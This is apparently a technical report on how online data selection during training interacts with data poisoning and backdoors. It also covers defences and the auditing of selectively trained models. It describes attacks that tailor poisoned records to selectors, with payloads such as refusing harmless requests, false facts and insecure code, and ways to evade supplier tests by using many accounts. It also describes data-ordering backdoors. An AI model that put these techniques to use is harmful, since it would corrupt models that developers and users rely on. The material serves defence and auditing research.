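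If the risk depends on the number of planted documents the model trains on, their survival rate is a better guide to it than E. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents and a rule keeps a tenth of the data for a single pass. If the planted documents survive at the average rate, the model trains on about 25 of them, probably too few for this backdoor to work. If they all survive, E is 10 and the model trains on all 250, as it would have without selection, so the rule neither reduces the risk nor adds to it. Over several epochs, however, a rule that keeps choosing the same documents could give them more training steps than ordinary training would.

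The risk doesn't depend only on the number of poisoned examples. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) kept that number, the model and the clean data fixed, and the backdoor's success rate still ranged from 3% to 80%, depending on which examples were used. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), where poisoned fine-tuning data gave models a hidden preference, success varied with the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples.

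The share also matters when poisoning lowers a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured the relative increase in perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on clean text. It was roughly

increase ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. They prove that a is normally 2 if the training objective depends smoothly on ε near the best clean model, but the measured values weren't whole numbers. If corrupted text has an enrichment factor of E after selection, this formula implies E^a times as much damage. An E of 3 would multiply the damage by 9 if a were 2, but only by about 1.7 if a were 0.5.

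### Attacks on instruction-tuning selectors

Ren and colleagues studied how a malicious supplier could exploit selection when a developer fine-tunes a language model. The developer has a clean pool of instructions with answers and accepts more records from outside suppliers. An automatic selector scores every record, and the developer trains only on the top 15%. The malicious supplier can tailor its records and score them with a copy of the selector. It can't change the selector, the clean data or the training, and it can't see which records the developer selects. Selection happens once, before fine-tuning, so the results are indirect evidence about online selection.

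The study covered six selectors. IFD rates records by difficulty, DEITA and AlpaGasus by quality, LESS and BIDS by their estimated influence on the model, and InsTag by the diversity of their content tags. Each planted record carried a payload, or harmful lesson: refuse harmless requests, state false facts or write insecure code. Planted records made up 6% to 10% of the pool in the main experiments. The table shows the results for tailored records. The last column compares a model trained on clean data with one trained on the selected data.

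| Payload | Selector | E | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | IFD | 6.07 | refusals rose from 0% to 94% |
| Refusing harmless requests | DEITA | 0.93 | refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
| False facts | DEITA | 3.64 | accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 7.2 points |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.20 | accuracy fell by 0.3 points |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | insecure answers rose from 0% to 57% |
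| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | not tested, because IFD selected none of the records |

Under IFD, the refusal records' high E came mostly from the supplier tailoring them to the selector. Their E was only 1.21 before tailoring and 6.07 after it, when they made up more than half of the data the developer trained on.

A selector that resisted one payload could still be highly vulnerable to another. DEITA slightly reduced the share of refusal records but chose all 93 insecure-code records, which rose from 6% of the pool to 42% of the selected data. This gives an E of 6.67, the highest possible value for a rule that keeps 15% of the pool. IFD was instead vulnerable to the refusal records. The attacked models' scores on general tests of knowledge and coding barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the attack.

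A comparison with random selection shows that the selector caused the concentration. Under LESS, the tailored refusal records had an E of 5.18, and the resulting model refused 19% of harmless requests. A random subset of the same size had an E of 1.11 and led to a refusal rate of 1%. IFD enriched refusal records only slightly more than LESS did but led to a refusal rate of 94%, so E alone doesn't determine the harm.

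The harm from false facts came from how many planted records IFD selected, not which ones. Ren and colleagues trained one model on 625 clean records and 200 planted ones that IFD had selected, and another on the same clean records and 200 planted ones drawn at random. Both scored 30.7% on the truthfulness test, compared with 36.2% for a model trained on clean data. Each result comes from a single run.

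The share of poisoned records also seems to matter more than their number here. Over three runs, accuracy fell by 6.2 points when the 200 planted records that were selected made up 24% of the training data. It fell by 3.4 points when the model trained on the whole pool, where 500 planted records made up 9% of the data, but this drop wasn't statistically significant. The experiment also doesn't show that the difference between the two drops is more than chance.

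The developer was not protected when poisoned examples were a small share of the pool, or when a better model did the scoring. False-fact records that made up only 1% of the pool had an E of 10.78 under a rule that kept the top 5%. When Ren and colleagues switched to larger models to compute the IFD scores, E rose from 2.84 to 7.04.

Developers who have examples of the payload can check a selector for this weakness before they train anything. Ren and colleagues measured the share of planted records that scored above the cutoff for the top 15% of clean records. The share was at least 59.6% in the vulnerable combinations of selector and payload, and at most 0.8% in the others. They checked only six combinations, so the gap may be less clear in others.

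### Requiring two selectors to agree

Because tailored records usually appeal to one selector and not to others, Ren and colleagues' defence requires two selectors to rank a record highly. The developer starts with the selector already in use and adds the available one whose ranking correlates with it least. Each record gets a percentile rank from both, with 0 as the best, and its final score is the worse of the two:

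score = max(rank under selector A, rank under selector B).

The developer then keeps the records with the lowest scores, up to the usual number. A planted record that ranks in the top 1% under DEITA but at 80% under IFD gets a score of 0.80 and drops out. A record that ranks at 20% under one method and 25% under the other gets a score of 0.25 and may stay.

With DEITA as the first selector, the defence lowered E from 6.67 to 0 for insecure code and from 3.59 to 0.67 for false facts. The attacked models wrote insecure code in 41 to 56 of 90 test answers, depending on the run, and the defended models wrote none. The damage from false facts fell by 75% in a single run, but about 6% of the selected records were still false.

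The combined rule uses the worse of each record's two ranks. When Ren and colleagues averaged the ranks instead, 7 insecure-code records got through, because a very good rank under one selector can make up for a poor one under the other. Using the second selector alone would also have blocked most of the planted records, but it would have kept only 51% to 60% of the best clean records that DEITA found, compared with 90% to 96% under the combined rule.

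The defence guarantees only that every selected record ranks above a certain level under both selectors, so a planted record that does well under both can still enter. Ren and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the combined rule and chooses the prepared records that do best under it. No insecure code got through, but E for false facts rose from 0.44 to 0.56, still below 1. They didn't test an attacker who writes new records to do well under both selectors.

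Requiring both selectors to agree could also remove valid rare records. If one selector ranks records in an uncommon dialect low, a high rank from the other can't keep them in the training set. This loss may not show in the share of good clean records that survive, because that share is an average over all of them. In online selection, the developer would also have to run a second scoring method at every step.

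### Backdoors that models learn quickly

Backdoored images often have low losses, unlike images with accidental label errors. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked the losses during ordinary training. Under every attack, the average loss fell faster on backdoored images than on clean ones. Under six of the nine, the average loss on backdoored images was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger is a much simpler clue to the label than the contents of a photograph, so the model learns it first.

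A rule that selects high-loss examples should soon drop most of these images. If they make up the lowest tenth of the loss ranking, Selective Backprop with β = 2 keeps about 0.3% of them and a third of all images, which gives an E of 0.01. This is an inference from the loss curves, since Li and colleagues didn't test high-loss selection.

This number probably overstates the protection. The loss on a backdoored image is low because the model has already learned the backdoor, and skipping the image afterwards doesn't undo that. Further training on clean data can gradually weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found for language models. But as the backdoor weakens, the loss on the planted examples should rise, and a high-loss rule would then select them again. The partial self-correction that helps a model relearn forgotten examples could therefore also preserve the backdoor.

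Small-loss selection, a common remedy for wrong labels, would probably increase the share of backdoored images in the training data, because they are among the first to reach a low loss. A developer who worries about both wrong labels and backdoors can't treat low loss as a sign of good data.

Nor can the developer simply discard the images with the lowest losses. Li and colleagues point out that some backdoored images keep a high loss, and that several strong attacks work with only 50 or 100 images. Later in training, many clean images have low losses too. Their own method therefore widens the gap first. Early in training it replaces each image's loss with

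sign(loss − 0.5) × loss,

which trains the model normally on images with a loss above 0.5 but pushes the loss back up when it falls below that level. Clean images tend to hover around 0.5, while backdoored ones drop too fast for the push to hold them. The method then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest losses and trains the model to get those wrong while it learns the rest. The resulting models were almost as accurate as models trained on clean data, and the triggers worked about as often as chance.

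#### Selecting uncertain examples as a defence

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) uses data selection as a defence against backdoor attacks. Models quickly become certain about backdoored images, so a subset of images the model is uncertain about should contain few of them. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, uncertainty-based rules selected subsets that contained less than 5% poisoned images on average.

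The moment of scoring turned out to be critical. Scores from a single epoch sometimes gave an almost clean subset, but more often let in many poisoned images. This got worse towards the end of training, when the model was certain about most clean images as well. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore average the entropy of the model's predictions over several epochs:

score(x) = (1/T) × Σ entropy of the prediction for x at epoch t, summed over T epochs,

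with the entropies rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each epoch. Selecting the images with the highest averages brought the poisoned share close to zero. Some stealthier attacks still got through, so the full method also trains the model to be less certain about images that already have high entropy, which separates them further from the poisoned ones. Finally, it trains a new model from scratch on the selected images.

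Ordinary online selection has neither of these safeguards. It scores each candidate at a single moment, which was unreliable in these tests, and it keeps training a model that may already have learned the backdoor.

The defence can also conflict with protecting small classes. Zhao and Wressnegger do not balance the selected images across classes, because balancing would make it more likely that poisoned images from the attacker's target class are selected. Guaranteeing each class a minimum share, which helps keep small classes from being pruned away, could therefore let poisoned images through the filter.

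### Poisoned text that models learn slowly

The loss pattern can be reversed in language-model fine-tuning. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on data that included 100 mislabelled examples linking the phrase "James Bond" to positive judgements. The model learned these examples more slowly than the clean data. It misjudged 21.4% of negative test texts containing the phrase after two epochs and 92.8% after ten.

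The next table shows how much of the training data, starting with the highest-loss examples, must be selected to include half of the poisoned examples. The last column gives the enrichment factor for a hypothetical rule that selects exactly this portion.

| Training before scoring | Slice with half of the poison | E in the slice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 2.2 |
| Two epochs | 6.3% | 7.9 |
| Six epochs | 53.2% | 0.9 |

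A high-loss rule would thus have favored the poisoned examples most strongly after two epochs, when the model hadn't yet learned most of them. Extra training on them at that point would probably have sped up the attack. By six epochs, the model had learned the poisoned examples and their losses no longer stood out.

Using the same ranking to remove data provided a partial defence. When the experimenters discarded the 6.3% of examples with the highest losses and trained again, the error rate on texts with the phrase fell to 35.2%, but ordinary accuracy also fell by 3 percentage points. High-loss selection would have favoured the examples that this defence discards.

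The contrast with backdoored images is probably due to pretraining. A language model has already learned a lot about what negative reviews look like before fine-tuning, and these labels contradict what it learned. An image classifier trained from scratch has no such prior training, so it learns a conspicuous trigger more easily than the real classes. Correctly labelled poison has no false label to raise its loss, and in the same study, 100 such examples containing the phrase still led to errors on 55.6% of the test texts.

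### Poisoned examples in active learning

Selecting images by uncertainty can protect against poisoned images that an attacker has not adapted to the selection rule, but an attacker can also exploit the rule. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked active learning, in which a model chooses unlabelled images for people to label. They planted images with a faint trigger in a pool that was already unfamiliar to the model. People labelled all of the planted images correctly, so the attack didn't depend on label errors.

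Their main measure, the poisoned selection rate, is the share of all poisoned images that the rule has picked so far. It is a survival rate, not the share of the selected data that is poisoned. In these experiments the rule picked 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds, so dividing the final rate by 10% gives E. The table shows one attack on CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the pool poisoned.

| Selection rule | Rate without tailoring | Rate with tailoring | E with tailoring |
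|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 0.9 |
| Smallest gap between the top two classes | 14.6% | 35.5% | 3.6 |
| Highest entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 8.9 |
| Lowest top probability | 28.5% | 95.8% | 9.6 |

The rate rose as the attacker put more effort into tailoring the images to the rule. It hardly rose after the first round, because nearly all the selected poison entered then. Selection by entropy picked 89.4% of the poisoned images in that round, so they made up about 45% of the images selected in it, but only about 4.5% of all images selected by the end of the tenth round were poisoned.

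The trigger worked on 43.7% of test images after selection by entropy and on 48.2% after selection by lowest top probability, compared with 16.4% after random selection. When the experimenters forced all the poisoned images into the first round, the trigger worked on 46.0%, so entropy and lowest top probability, the two most vulnerable rules, helped the attacker about as much as guaranteed selection did.

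Without tailoring, the direction of the effect depended on the data. With another kind of trigger, selection by entropy picked 85.4% of the poisoned images on SVHN but only 2.0% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where random selection picked 12.8%. The Fashion-MNIST result resembles the protection that Zhao and Wressnegger found, but the SVHN result shows that this protection is unreliable.

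The attacker in these experiments had a copy of the model used for selection. When Zhi and colleagues tailored the images to a different model, the rule picked them about as often as random selection would. This suggests that online selection by current loss or uncertainty would be harder to exploit over a long training run, since the model changes at every step and an outsider rarely has a copy. A frozen scoring model that anyone can download is an easier target. Ren and colleagues' supplier needed only a copy of the selector, not access to the model being trained.

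### Learnability scores with clean and poisoned reference data

For the learnability score, the outcome should depend on whether the reference model has learned the attack. The following example is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result, and its losses are invented. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify any photograph with a small yellow square as a frog, and adds photographs of dogs with the square and the label "frog" to the training data.

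| Situation | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Learnability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference data, backdoor not yet learned | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| Clean reference data, backdoor already learned | 0.1 | 4.2 | −4.1 |
| Poisoned reference data, backdoor not yet learned | 4.0 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Poisoned reference data, backdoor already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

With clean reference data, the planted photograph's learnability score starts near zero, like that of any other mislabelled dog. If the model learns the backdoor anyway, the score becomes strongly negative. As the backdoor fades, a high-loss rule would select the photograph again, but the learnability score would not, because it can't rise much above zero while the reference model's loss stays high.

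This protection depends on the label being false. If the attacker puts the square on photographs of real frogs, a clean reference model can predict the label from the frog, and each photograph scores about as high as an ordinary frog photograph that the current model hasn't learned. The method would then select the poisoned photographs at roughly the normal rate.

When the reference data are poisoned, the score makes poisoned examples more likely to be selected. The reference model predicts "frog" from the square and the current model doesn't yet, so the planted photograph gets a high score as an example that is learnable but not yet learned. It keeps its priority until the current model has learned the backdoor. Its score then drops to zero, and the selected batches look normal again. If all such photographs rank at the top and the rule keeps a tenth of the candidates, their E is 10 until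 the model has learned the backdoor.

An attacker can poison the reference data without direct access to it if the developer draws the held-out set at random from a poisoned pool, since planted records enter it in proportion. With 250 planted documents and a tenth of the pool held out, about 25 would end up in the reference data. That may be too few for the reference model to learn the backdoor, since even 100 documents failed when Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch. In their fine-tuning experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo, however, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for one backdoor to work more than 80% of the time. A reference set from a separate, trusted source avoids this risk better than a random split.

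### Harm from the order of the data

An attacker who controls the order of the training data can harm a model without adding poisoned examples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) left every image and label unchanged and sorted the data by the loss of a small second model, trained alongside the main one. Each example still appeared once per epoch, as in ordinary training.

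Order matters because each step starts from the parameters that the previous steps produced. For one epoch of batches with a small learning rate η, the parameters at the end are approximately

start − η × Σ g_j + η² × Σ H_j × g_k, with the last sum over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j.

Here g_j is the gradient of the loss on batch j at the start of the epoch, and H_j is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches. Its effects tend to even out when the order is random, but sorting can make them add up.

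Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 reached a test accuracy of 90.5%. When Shumailov and colleagues kept the random batches but sorted them by loss, accuracy fell to 78–80%. When they sorted the individual images, so that each batch contained images with similar or deliberately alternating losses, it fell to 26–31%. Even these figures come from the first epoch, before the attack began, because the models did little better than guessing afterwards. On a set of news articles, sorting whole batches had almost no effect, while sorting individual articles lowered accuracy from 90.9% to as little as 56.5%.

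The CIFAR-10 runs used a learning rate of 0.1 with the Adam optimizer, far above the common setting of about 0.001. The damage would probably be smaller at more typical learning rates, because the order-dependent term grows with the square of the learning rate, and Shumailov and colleagues note that the attacks need a sufficiently high one.

They also installed backdoors using only clean, correctly labeled images, by choosing which images went into each batch. In this attack, the attacker could repeat some images and leave out others, as online selection does. The trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the model and 68% without access, compared with 99% for a conventional attack with altered images.

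In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, backdoors worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. When all of them came at the beginning, later training on clean data mostly removed the backdoor. A selection rule that keeps selecting poisoned examples throughout training could therefore help an attacker more than one that selects them only early on.

In online selection, the scoring code determines which examples go into each batch. Someone who can alter the scores, the scoring model or the data loader can therefore change what the model trains on without editing any training records, and inspecting the stored data set would not reveal the tampering.

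## Auditing a selectively trained model

Checking the stored data is only the first step in auditing a selectively trained model. The auditor needs to answer four separate questions:

1. What was in the pool?
2. Which examples did the rule select, and how often?
3. How much did each selected example count?
4. What did the model learn?

### Two runs on the same data

Suppose two developers train the same image classifier on the same 100,000 photographs, of which 5,000 are mislabeled and another 2,000 show a rare species of frog. Each developer trains on a million images, counting repeats. One draws them at random. The other scores ten million candidates and keeps the 10% with the highest losses, which gives both the mislabeled photographs and the frog photographs an enrichment factor of 6.

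| | Uniform selection | High-loss selection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the pool | 5% | 5% |
| Rare frogs in the pool | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong labels in the training batches | 5% | 30% |
| Rare frogs in the training batches | 2% | 12% |
| Average uses of each mislabelled or rare-frog photograph | 10 | 60 |
| Average uses of each other photograph | 10 | 6.2 |

A complete and accurate description of the pool would be the same for both runs, although one model trained on six times as many wrong labels as the other.

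How much an example affected training depends on the weight and learning rate at each use, as well as the number of uses. With full importance weighting, the 60 uses of a mislabelled photograph in the high-loss run would have the same total weight as 10 ordinary uses.

The weights given to examples during training don't determine what the model learned, so an auditor also has to test the model itself. Byrd and Lipton trained large networks with different class weights, and the networks ended up almost the same.

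### What documentation rules ask

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form mostly covers the data pool. Its questions on size, language and type of content concern the data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model". Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

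One question requires a provider that used only part of a large public data set to describe its general approach to choosing that part. The answer could cover examples that online selection never picked, but providers don't have to say how often the model trained on the others. The question also doesn't apply to scraped, licensed or user data. For scraped data, providers list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content collected, so a small website might not appear even if the model trained on its content disproportionately often.

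The section on removing illegal content explicitly leaves out "data selection practices" that aim to make the model more capable. Providers also don't have to disclose the exact mix of their sources. The European Commission says it wanted to protect confidential information about how companies curate data and train models. A provider can describe selection in an optional field, but the two developers in the example could give the same answers in the required fields.

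The obligation has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, while older models have until August 2, 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider.

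A datasheet, which documents a data set, can't record selection during training, because many different runs may use the same data. A model card, which documents a trained model, could record it, but Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which found that only 44.2% of models had one.

Some developers disclose their selection rule. The SigLIP 2 paper gives the scoring method, the reference model and the share of candidates kept. That share sets an upper limit on the enrichment factor, but an outsider can't calculate the actual factor for any group.

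### What to record in a selection log

A selection log can answer the questions about what the rule selected and how much each example counted. It needs an entry for every candidate the rule scored, including the rejected ones. Otherwise an auditor can't distinguish a group that the rule kept rejecting from one that rarely came up as a candidate. A simple format uses 29 bytes per entry:

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
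|---|---|---|
| Example identifier | 8 | Finds the stored record |
| Training step | 4 | Gives the order and the learning rate |
| Score | 4 | Shows why the rule chose or rejected the example |
| Decision | 1 | Records whether the model trained on it |
| Weight | 4 | Shows how much it counted |
| Source | 4 | Identifies the supplier or website |
| Scoring model version | 2 | Identifies the model and code that produced the score |
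| Reference model version | 2 | Identifies the model behind a learnability score |

Records for a billion scored examples would take 29 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Storing the step and the model versions once per batch, the source once per example and the weight only for selected examples would reduce this to about 13 gigabytes. If SigLIP 2's final stage trained on 4 billion selected pairs, the model that kept a quarter of its candidates scored 16 billion. Without these reductions, those records would take 464 gigabytes.

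Saved models take up more space. A checkpoint of a billion-parameter model needs 4 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so 100 checkpoints need 400 gigabytes. Selecting individual tokens also makes the log larger. For a trillion tokens, recording each decision as one bit takes 125 gigabytes, and two-byte scores add 2 terabytes.

For learnability scores, the log should contain both losses, because their difference alone can't distinguish a photograph the model has already learned from a mislabelled one.

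The log should record decisions even if the auditor has the selection code and the random seed. *OVIG* (2026) notes that different chips can round numbers and order calculations differently. A tiny difference in loss could change which candidate takes the last place in a batch, and later batches could then differ too.

### Inclusion rates by group

An auditor can use the log to calculate each group's inclusion rate, which is the share of its scored candidates that the rule selected. In the high-loss run, the rule selected 120,000 of the 200,000 rare-frog candidates, or 60%, compared with 10% overall.

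The auditor should calculate the rates for separate stretches of training as well as for the whole run. A rule that selects 20% of a group's candidates in the first half and none in the second has an average rate of 10%, the same as uniform selection in this example. It also helps to count how many different members of the group the model trained on, because a high rate can come from a few examples that the rule picked repeatedly.

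Often nobody has recorded which group each example belongs to. An auditor can then label a random sample from the pool and another from the selected examples, and compare the group's share in each. The samples must be large if the group is small. If the auditor labels 500 photographs from each, about 10 from the pool and 60 from the selected examples will show the rare frog, and the 95% range for the enrichment factor will run from about 3 to 12. Labelling 5,000 photographs from the pool instead of 500 narrows the range to about 4.4 to 8.1.

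This works only for groups that somebody thinks to look for and that people can recognize. For example, people may be able to identify a frog's species from a photograph but not a writer's age or first language from a comment.

### Checking the most-selected examples by hand

A high inclusion count shows that the rule kept picking an example, but not why. Zhou and colleagues attributed the repeated selection in their experiment to wrong labels, which they could have tested directly by inspecting the images.

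An auditor could draw 200 of the most-selected examples at random, mix them with 200 random examples from the pool, and ask people to label them without seeing the recorded labels or which sample each example came from. The labellers should also mark ambiguous, corrupted, and rare but valid examples. If 60 of the most-selected examples and 10 of the others turn out to be mislabelled, the estimated error rates are 30% and 5%, with a 95% range of about 24% to 36% for the higher one. This would be strong evidence that the rule disproportionately selects mislabelled examples.

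The sample can't rule out poisoning, because planted images can have correct labels and faint triggers, as in Zhi and colleagues' active-learning attack.

### The test for over-selected suppliers

If the log includes each record's supplier, a statistical test can identify suppliers whose records the rule picks unusually often. Ren and colleagues propose this as the first part of their defence against tailored records. The test assumes that a record's chance of selection does not depend on its supplier. Under that assumption, the number of records selected from one supplier follows a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful from a mixed bag.

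For a pool of N records, of which the rule selects k, a supplier of n records should have

expected number selected = n × k / N,

with a standard deviation of

√[ n × (k / N) × (1 − k / N) × (N − n) / (N − 1) ].

If the rule selects 10,000 records from a pool of 100,000, a supplier of 1,000 records can expect 100 of them to be selected by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9.4. If the rule selects 300 of the supplier's records, the count is 21 standard deviations above the expected number, far beyond chance, and the enrichment factor is 3.

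An auditor who tests many suppliers has to allow for false alarms. At the usual 5% level, 100 honest suppliers would produce about five. The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. With 100 suppliers, the most extreme result must have a probability below 0.05/100, or 0.0005. For a supplier of 1,000 records, this raises the threshold from about 117 selected records to about 133. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged suppliers.

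Ren and colleagues checked the Holm version by shuffling records among equal-sized suppliers 1,000 times, so that no supplier had an unusual share of high-scoring records. That version flagged at least one supplier in 2.9% to 5.1% of the simulations.

A flag justifies a closer look but does not prove an attack. The test also flags honest suppliers of unusually useful data, because a good rule should select their records more often than average. Under high-loss selection, it also flags suppliers with records of rare species or careless labellers. Hand-labelling some of the supplier's selected records can help distinguish these cases. A count far below the expected number also justifies a closer look. If the rule selects only 40 of 1,000 records from a supplier of Bengali text, the shortfall is more than six standard deviations, and the model may be missing most of that material.

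An attacker can avoid detection by using many accounts. Suppose the supplier with 300 selected records splits its 1,000 records among 50 accounts of 20 each. Each account would then have about 6 selected records, when 2 would be expected. A count of 6 or more would occur by chance about 1% of the time, which is too often to stand out among so many accounts. When Ren and colleagues divided the planted records among six suppliers, the Benjamini–Hochberg version detected 48% of the false-fact cases and 34% of the insecure-code cases, while the Holm version detected 28.5% and 17%.

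Their test is for a single selection before training, so an auditor can't apply it to counts added up over online selection. If a rule picks the same 130 records from a supplier in each of ten passes, the total is 1,300 instead of the expected 1,000. Treating the passes as independent puts this total 10 standard deviations above the expected number, but the evidence is no stronger than in one pass, where 130 is 3.2 standard deviations above the expected 100. A permutation test avoids this problem by keeping each record's total count, shuffling the supplier names across records many times and checking how often a supplier gets such a high total by chance.

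### Comparing with a uniform run

An auditor can't tell from the log whether selection made the model better or worse. That requires a second model trained on the same pool with uniform selection and the same amount of computation. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, scoring ten candidates and training on one takes as long as 13 forward passes, while uniform selection takes 3 per training example. The uniform run can therefore train on about 4.3 times as many examples.

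Comparing models after the same number of training steps isolates the effect of choosing different examples, so an auditor needs this comparison to find out what selection did to a rare group. It ignores the computation used to score examples, which is why a developer deciding whether selection is worthwhile needs a comparison at equal computation instead.

One run of each kind may not be enough. Worst-class accuracy under the learnability score on Clothing-1M had a standard deviation of about 10 points across runs. If both methods vary that much, an auditor would need about 16 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference. That many runs is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model, so an auditor may have to use smaller models and accept that the results might not carry over.

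Mindermann, Bankes, Hu and their respective colleagues made comparisons of this general type, although not all of them held total computation equal. They trained the models for their own experiments, so these studies aren't audits of deployed models.

#### Averages and small groups

Average accuracy can rise while a small group does worse, as happened to the worst class in Clothing-1M under the learnability score. If a group makes up 1% of the test data and its accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, the average falls by only 0.4 points, which a slight improvement in other groups would offset.

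Accuracy figures for each group are reliable only if the groups have enough test examples. With 50 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points. The lowest of many such results also tends to be too low. If 100 groups with 50 test examples each all have a true accuracy of 80%, the worst measured result will probably be around 65%. An auditor can avoid this bias by finding the worst group on one half of the test data and measuring its accuracy on the other half.

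#### Wrong labels in the test data

Random errors in the test labels make models look more alike. In a task with two classes, if a share q of the labels is wrong, the measured difference between two models is

measured difference = (1 − 2q) × true difference.

With 10% wrong labels, a difference of 10 points appears as 8.

Systematic errors are worse because they can reverse the result. Suppose 20% of the photographs of a rare frog species were taken from the same angle, and annotators labelled these "toad" in both the training and test data. A model that recognizes every frog scores 80% on this species, and one that has learned the annotators' mistake scores 100%. A selection rule that repeats these errors would then seem to improve accuracy on the species. Such mistakes matter most in small groups, whose test data also takes the least work to relabel by hand.

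### Data attribution when order and weights vary

Data attribution estimates how the model would have been different without a particular training example. A common method, TracIn, adds up the example's effect at every step that used it. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) gives the formula as

influence = Σ η_j × (∇f · ∇L), summed over the steps j whose batch contained the example,

where η_j is the learning rate at step j, ∇f is the gradient of a quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test photograph, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the training example. A positive total means that training on the example lowered the test loss. With importance weighting, each term also needs the example's weight. The calculation therefore requires a log of the batches and the model's parameters at each step, or at enough steps for an approximation.

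Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that uneven selection and changing learning rates are straightforward to account for by replaying the training log, if one exists. Among such training details, the optimizer caused the largest error. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which also uses earlier gradients and scales each parameter's step separately.

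Deng and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of retraining the model with the example left out at one step. For a GPT-2 model, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.43 to 0.83. Long runs and high learning rates still caused errors. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the corrected method's correlation fell from 0.67 at the lowest learning rate to 0.28 at the highest.

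#### Short and long stretches of training

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026) found that attribution can work over a short stretch of training but fail over a whole run. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on web text and arithmetic. They estimated the effect of each block of text by working backwards through the training updates, and checked the estimates by retraining without sets of blocks.

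Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the calculation grew so large that 44.7% of the estimates were unusable. Limiting their size made every estimate usable but hardly better than chance, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.22. Over 100-step stretches, the larger model's correlations were 0.86 to 0.99.

Even accurate rankings of single blocks held only for the run that produced them. With a different random seed, batch size or optimizer, the correlation between rankings was at most 0.09. Patterns for whole kinds of data did hold across runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were each more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and also among the most harmful 5%. An auditor can therefore be more confident that a kind of data mattered than that a single record did.

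A kind of training data can be essential even when the effects of its helpful and harmful blocks nearly cancel out. When Lee and colleagues removed all the blocks of worked examples from a later part of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same number of random blocks.

#### When an example changes later selections

With online selection, removing an example changes the model, which changes the losses and therefore which examples the rule selects later. Standard attribution keeps the later batches the same, so it misses this effect, and a log alone doesn't solve the problem.

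Suppose a dog image labelled "frog" makes the model worse at recognizing frogs. Correctly labelled frog images then have higher losses, so the selection rule picks more of them and the model recovers. If an auditor removes the dog image but keeps the later batches unchanged, the model still gets the extra frog images, so the auditor overestimates how much harm the dog image did.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, proves that replaying the log cannot in general recover an example's full effect when the learner influences its own later data. Replaying the log can even make a helpful example look harmful. The proofs concern reinforcement learning and bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. Rege doesn't study batch selection, but batch selection involves the same kind of feedback.

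Rege also shows when logged data are enough. The learner must affect later data only through a known selection rule, and every outcome that could follow the change must have had some chance of occurring in the original run. A random selection rule with known probabilities could meet these conditions. A rule that always takes the highest losses generally doesn't, because removing an example could lead to batches that the original run could never have produced. In that case, an auditor with enough computing power can retrain the model with the selection rule switched on.

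### Memorization and membership tests

An auditor may also want to know whether repeated selection made the model memorize particular records. Feldman's definition compares models trained with and without an example, which requires many training runs. Comparing frequently selected examples with others doesn't work, because the rule selects hard examples, which differ from easy ones in other ways.

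A developer can prepare a fairer test before training. Suppose the pool includes 100 harmless records, each with a different random string of digits, and the developer forces half of them into training ten times and the other half once. If the model then completes the strings from the first half more often, the extra repetitions caused the difference. The test measures this effect only on random strings, and ordinary records may be easier or harder to memorize.

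Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. Most methods rely on unusually confident predictions. *CoLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the selection rule on many overlapping subsets of the data and counts how often the rule picks a given record. This requires the selection rule, the share of data it keeps and a set of candidate records.

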